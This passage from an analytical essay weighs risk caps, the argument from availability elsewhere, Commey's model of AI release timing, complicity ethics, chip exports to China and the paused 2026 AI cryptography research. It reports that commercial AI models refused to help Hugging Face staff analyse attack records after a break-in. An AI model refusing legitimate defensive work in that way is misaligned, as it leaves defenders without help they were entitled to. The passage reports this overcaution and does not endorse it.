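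Larger units have the opposite defect. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc Québécois objected to Bill C-233 on the grounds that American forces will always be at some risk of hitting civilians, so a strict reading would halt all exports to the United States. His point applies to any large recipient, because nearly every big army will commit at least one violation in ten years, even if it investigates and punishes its soldiers. A limit for a large unit therefore has to apply to the amount or rate of harm instead of the chance that any harm occurs.

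The best unit of assessment probably depends on how the harm arises. When parts become dangerous in combination, officials need a record of what each recipient has received. When spares go into a common pool, officials cannot follow each part, so they need to assess the programme as a whole. If the risks are independent and their harms simply add up, a supplier that decides by expected value can keep judging items one at a time.

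### What a cap on total risk would need

Under a marginal-risk test, every AI release in a long series can pass because the baseline moves with each one. A cap on total risk would avoid this problem, but it would need a common measure. Counting shipments is easy but counts a box of bolts the same as a missile, while counting expected harm requires estimates that suppliers have reasons to understate. Someone would also have to collect figures from every supplier and have the power to refuse further transfers once the cap was reached.

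A fixed cap on total risk works better if the supplier also weighs benefit against risk when choosing whom to supply. Suppose the cap is one expected misuse a year, which allows 1,000 transfers at a risk of 0.1% each, and 2,000 users apply. Half would each produce 3 units of benefit, and half would each produce 1. Serving applicants in random order would produce about 2,000 units, while choosing the more valuable uses would produce about 3,000.

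A cap on total risk also has to account for old transfers. A rifle may stay in use for decades and a downloaded model can be copied indefinitely, so a cap that resets each year would ignore most of the risk from items already in circulation. A cap that never removed old transfers from the total would eventually stop all supply, even if many of the items counted had worn out or defenders had learned to counter them.

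The four rules depend on these choices to different degrees.

| Rule | Independent risks | Parts dangerous only together | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Consistent for any number if harms add | Works if the supplier counts what the recipient already has | Needs figures from the others |
| Threshold | Can approve every item and still produce a near-certain misuse | Finds nothing if it tests parts singly | Each supplier can stay under its own limit |
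| Precautionary | Keeps the total low by refusing early | May block many harmless parts | Suppliers may refuse because they cannot see the total |
| Marginal risk | Each step can look small | May place all the harm on whoever completes the set | Each supplier can point to the others |

Balancing handles accumulated risk best in theory, but a licensing officer who does not know what else the recipient has bought will misjudge the total, however carefully she weighs the single shipment. A precautionary supplier is safer in that position, though its caution prevents some legitimate uses. Better records only partly help the marginal-risk rule, because a supplier that learns what its competitors have sold may also learn that its own refusal would change nothing.

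## Whether availability elsewhere justifies supply

The argument "If we do not supply it, someone else will" combines two claims. The factual claim is that a refused recipient would get an adequate equivalent from another source. The moral claim is that a supplier does nothing wrong by providing what the recipient would have had anyway. The factual claim may be false, and even if it is true, supplying can still be wrong.

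### Which users have somewhere else to go

In the worked example, each request carries an expected benefit of 0.999 and an expected harm of 2.0, so supplying loses about 1.00. This assumes that a refused applicant gets nothing. If some applicants could get an equivalent elsewhere, supplying them changes nothing, and only the others count:

gain from supplying = 0.999 × (share of legitimate users with no alternative) − 2.0 × (share of misusers with no alternative)

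| Misusers who could go elsewhere | Legitimate users who could go elsewhere | Benefit added | Harm added | Net result per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 1.60 | −1.40 |

If both groups are equally able to go elsewhere, the benefit and the harm shrink in the same proportion, so the supplier should still refuse. Even at 99% availability, supplying loses about 0.01 per request. Equal availability elsewhere makes the decision matter less, but it is not a reason to supply.

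The answer could change if misusers and legitimate users are not equally likely to have an alternative. In the example, supplying is worthwhile only if the share of misusers with no alternative is less than about half the share of legitimate users with none. If a misuse did ten times as much harm, the misusers' share would have to be less than about a twentieth of the legitimate users' share.

Misusers may find it easier or harder than legitimate users to get the same thing elsewhere. They may be willing to steal or smuggle, which most hospitals and universities are not. But if other suppliers check their customers carefully, a vaccine laboratory can easily go to one of them, while a would-be attacker cannot. The argument from availability is therefore weaker the more carefully other suppliers check their customers.

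The word "adequate" also matters. Suppose 80% of misusers could go elsewhere, but only for an inferior product that does half the harm. Refusing to supply prevents 0.4 units of harm from those with no alternative and 0.8 from those who settle for the inferior product. That total of 1.2 exceeds the 0.8 units of benefit lost, so supplying now produces a net loss of 0.40 instead of a net gain of 0.40.

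### Commey's model of delay

A substitute that arrives in two years is less useful to an attacker than one on sale today. Commey adds timing to the comparison by asking whom a laboratory delays when it withholds an AI model, and for how long.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they cannot get the original. Opportunistic attackers mostly misuse whatever is easy to obtain. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders access before a public release, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

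Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, which covers any route, including theft and a foreign release. The average wait is 1/λ. In his illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

His first proposition is that withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. (The model counts earlier time more heavily than later time.) The second gives the capability that an immediate release adds to a group by a later date, t years away:

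added capability = usefulness to the group × e^(−λt)

The last factor is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. At the baseline rates, this chance after one year is about 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so a release that is equally useful to both adds more for defenders. That difference alone would not justify supply in the worked example. If adversaries are the misusers and defenders are the legitimate users, the result is 0.999 × 0.50 − 2.0 × 0.39, a loss of about 0.28 per request.

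A release can also add more to adversaries than to defenders. If adversaries would need five years on average to get the capability without it, and defenders eight months, the release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Opportunistic attackers usually have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability.

The third proposition concerns a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability. The case for release over control gets stronger the faster adversaries find substitutes, and there may be a rate of substitution above which release is better. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, no such threshold exists. Under the fourth proposition, the threshold is lower when defenders' work protects other people as well as themselves, provided that release brings in enough additional defenders.

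The fifth gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine, because the adversaries are so much faster.

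Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another model leaves that state's capability unchanged and deprives defenders of it, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse and lasting damage to outweigh the loss to defenders.

### Simulations and missing measurements

Commey then compared the four policies by computer, in a version where a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm. With the baseline figures, a head start of 1.72 years came first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access came third and release with few restrictions last.

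He repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

How often controlled access came out best depended more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries could get substitutes. Its share of cases fell from 25.3% in the quarter of the range where adversaries got substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they got them fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. A laboratory that cites only what a foreign intelligence service could get elsewhere therefore leaves out opportunistic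 misusers, who probably matter more to the decision.

The model treats access as all or nothing. It also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a single foreign release can supply everyone on the same day. None of the baseline figures was measured, and Commey lists the time each group needs to get a substitute among the quantities nobody has measured.

The evidence is indirect. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But an organisation that can download a model may lack the hardware to use it as a substitute. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which most small organisations do not have.

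Defenders can also lack access when they need it most. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Withholding delayed only the defender in this case, but one case does not show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

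### Glover, complicity and integrity

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines the case where the factual claim is true and refusal would change nothing. In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits the world would be better if nobody did such work, but says somebody else would take the job if he turned it down. Glover noted that people had defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way.

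Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, but he thought people often say "no difference" when they mean a small one. Like Parfit's torturers, Glover's imagined bandits each do harm too small to notice, but together they leave a village without lunch. He also wanted to count side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. An arms company that refuses a sale might delay the buyer by six months, raise the price or persuade a competitor to refuse too. Once small differences and side effects are counted, refusal probably makes no difference much less often than sellers say.

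If the buyer would get the same goods elsewhere, a consequentialist has no objection to the sale, but many people still do. The gun dealer in the earlier example, whose customer has talked about shooting his wife, could point to another gun shop across the street. Most people would say that he should refuse anyway, because he must not take part in a murder even if he cannot prevent it. A contract killer could make the same excuse, and nobody would accept it.

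Bernard Williams made a related argument, based on integrity, two years before Glover's paper. In his example, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more consideration to weigh, even though people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

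The consequentialist reply is that if George refuses the job, he avoids complicity but people die because of the rival's faster research. That seems right if George can be confident about what the rival would do, and if taking the job doesn't change him. But the reply supports few commercial sales. George would accept the job to slow the work down, whereas a company that sells exactly what its competitor would have sold helps only its shareholders and employees. Someone who objects to complicity therefore gives up very little by refusing such a sale. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when refusal would make legitimate users lose a lot, as in the 80% and 20% case.

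### The World Court's ruling on Bosnia

International law rejects the argument from availability for at least one duty, the duty to prevent genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed in this duty at Srebrenica in Bosnia. It held that a state cannot escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would not have been enough. The court considered such proof difficult and also irrelevant, because several states that each did their duty might together have prevented the genocide.

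If two countries can each fully supply an army, each can truthfully say that its refusal alone would make no difference. If both act on this reasoning, the army gets its weapons, although the two countries could have prevented this by refusing together.

The court did consider what difference Serbia could have made when it decided on compensation. It ordered no payment because it could not conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. Availability elsewhere was therefore no defence to the breach, but it could reduce what the state owed.

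The ruling is about genocide, so it does not settle whether a government may sell rifles to an army with a mediocre record on the grounds that a neighbour would otherwise sell them. The Arms Trade Treaty's articles on prohibition and export assessment do not mention other suppliers. Males and Steyn record that Britain relied on nearly the opposite argument over the F-35, saying that a refusal would make too much difference because Britain is the only source of many critical parts.

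### The unilateralist's curse

A capability can be available elsewhere because another supplier made a mistake. Suppose supplying a capability would do more harm than good, and each of five possible suppliers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one supplies it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten suppliers, it is about 89%.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think the finding is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. In effect, the most optimistic member of the group makes the decision for everyone.

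The argument from availability makes this worse. Once the most optimistic supplier has gone ahead, the other four can say that the capability is already available. A supplier that expects another to go ahead may even decide to go first.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that a supplier in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if a majority agrees. In the example, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about 6%, provided their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading test, they will be wrong together, and a vote does not help.

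Giving every supplier a veto would create the opposite problem. If supplying were beneficial and each of five suppliers independently had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it 67% of the time.

### Rules that take other suppliers into account

American export law treats availability abroad as a reason to relax a control. Under the export regulations, the government can find that an item has *foreign availability* if the destination country can actually get it from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, so that the American control is ineffective. The president can still keep the control on national security grounds while diplomats try to persuade the other suppliers to stop.

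In February 2015 the Commerce Department made such a finding about plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into computer chips, because a Chinese company was making comparable ones. The United States has since restored controls on some advanced etching equipment. Availability can therefore be a reasonable ground for a decision, but it may not last, because the most advanced version of a product may again come from only a few suppliers.

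These criteria are stricter than the usual sales argument, because a competitor with a small stock of inferior machines does not meet them. But they depend only on whether the *country* can get the item. They don't compare misusers with legitimate users, and that comparison matters most in the substitution calculation.

EU states try to influence what other suppliers do. Under the common rules on arms exports, a state that refuses a licence tells the other members why. Before any of them licenses an essentially identical deal, it must consult the state that refused, and explain its decision if it goes ahead. Similar rules cover dual-use goods. Under the weaker rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member that approves a deal another member refused only has to report it within 60 days after the approval, and only for certain sensitive dual-use goods.

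Consultation is a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, because the second government learns what worried the first. If it cut each supplier's chance of error from 20% to 10%, the chance that at least one of five would supply would fall from 67% to 41%. No state has a veto, so an overly cautious one cannot block the others. But a buyer can still go to a supplier outside the EU.

### AI chips for China

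The argument over American chip sales to China is largely about what Chinese buyers could get instead. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

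A rule in January 2026 put this into effect. Commey explains that officials' default had been to refuse a licence for H200-class chips, and they now consider applications case by case, with conditions. Guidance in May kept the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the chips are going.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defends licensed chip sales to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, build a protected market. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

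Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's AI chips clearly exist. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. By the autumn, Eric Xu of Huawei was saying that Huawei's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

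But a large market share does not show that buyers have enough chips. Huawei can lead the Chinese market while its customers go short if Nvidia can sell very little there. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, partly because export controls limit its ability to expand.

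This is good evidence that Chinese buyers cannot simply replace Nvidia. It overstates the shortage, though, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei's output should be compared with Chinese demand. Under the American criteria, Huawei's chips still look doubtful as a substitute in both quantity and quality.

Chinese developers have other routes too. Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, though he says the company did not know (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, in which Chinese developers use American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

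The availability of smuggled chips is a poor argument for legal sales. The chips come from an American company, so they do not meet the requirement for a source outside the United States, and the government can prevent some of the smuggling by enforcing its own rules.

Who gets the scarce chips also matters. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of computing power a year, 10 of them for the army, but can get only 50 without legal American sales. If the army has first claim, it gets all 10, and the other buyers get 40 of the 90 they want. Refusing to sell then leaves only civilian companies short, which favours supply. Opponents of sales can answer that the danger lies in what those companies would build. If a company would have used the missing units to train a powerful model that the army could adopt, its shortage would delay the army too.

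If Huang is right about the protected market, a refusal today could make substitutes more available later. But Somala and Bye's finding suggests that a shortage of manufacturing equipment limits Huawei more than a lack of customers does. A government could therefore sell some chips and withhold the equipment, which would reduce Huawei's sales without helping it produce more. That policy would give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime.

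### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The dispute over AI and encryption is about whether to produce and share dangerous knowledge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

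VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration, besides wanting secrecy, asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Google had also reported progress, though less than the other two. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused, but a day later Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Reuters had confirmed they had.

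The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing the research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but wants the discoveries to continue because cryptographers trust a system that many people have tried and failed to break. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

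The companies cited her in their statement and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones. Two of them found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view, since a third could presumably do the same. It is weaker evidence of what others could do, because both companies have exceptionally capable models and a great deal of computing power.

Her argument is strongest against a permanent halt. A temporary pause can still help if it delays adversaries while defenders replace their encryption. Commey's formula for an unlimited head start, μ / (μ + λ), gives an idea of how much. If organisations need three years on average to change their systems and adversaries need two to find the weaknesses, an organisation has a 40% chance of changing in time. If secrecy and a pause doubled the adversaries' time to four years, the chance would rise to 57%. If organisations instead took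 one year and adversaries still took two, it would be 67%. With both improvements, it would be 80%.

In this illustration, replacing the vulnerable encryption quickly matters more than keeping the method of breaking it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But even a prompt change does not protect old messages, because an adversary who has already copied the encrypted text can read it once the method is available.

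The argument from availability also leaves out the risk of theft, which the officials feared. Research in an American laboratory can create a new source for an adversary, who may be able to steal a finished method long before discovering it alone. Someone who thinks both theft and rediscovery are likely, but that theft would be much quicker, could reasonably support a pause. Good enough security would address the same fear without stopping the work.

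Publishing the methods would be harder to justify than continuing the research. Defenders mainly need to know which systems to replace, and they can act on a warning without learning how the attack works, but an attacker needs the method. Publication would therefore help attackers a lot and defenders fairly little, although it would let outside cryptographers check the claims.

### How the four rules treat availability

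A balancing supplier that compares supplying with refusing has to count the substitutes available both to people who would misuse the capability and to those who would benefit from it. The marginal-risk rule counts only the harm that supply adds, so the two rules can lead to different decisions. The table applies both to the worked example, with the marginal-risk limit set at an illustrative 0.25 units of added harm per request.

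| | No alternatives | 90% of both groups have one | 80% of misusers, 20% of legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm added | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Benefit added | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Balancing | Refuse | Refuse | Supply |
| Threshold of 0.05% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Precautionary | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Marginal risk | Refuse | Supply | Refuse |

In the middle column, the marginal-risk supplier approves requests that do more harm than good because the harm it adds is small, and in the last column it refuses requests that do more good than harm. A supplier could correct both mistakes by weighing the added harm against the added benefit, but it would then be using the balancing rule.

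Under a threshold rule, availability makes no difference, because a recipient is just as likely to misuse a rifle whether or not another shop sells the same one. The rule therefore fits the argument from complicity and the Bosnia ruling. It also means the supplier refuses legitimate users in the last column, even though most misusers are armed anyway.

A precautionary supplier could consider availability only if somebody proved that misusers already had an equivalent. This is easier to prove for a product on open sale than for a capability that a rival might develop next year. It is almost impossible to prove for a secret mathematical discovery, because an adversary who had made it would have strong reason to hide it.
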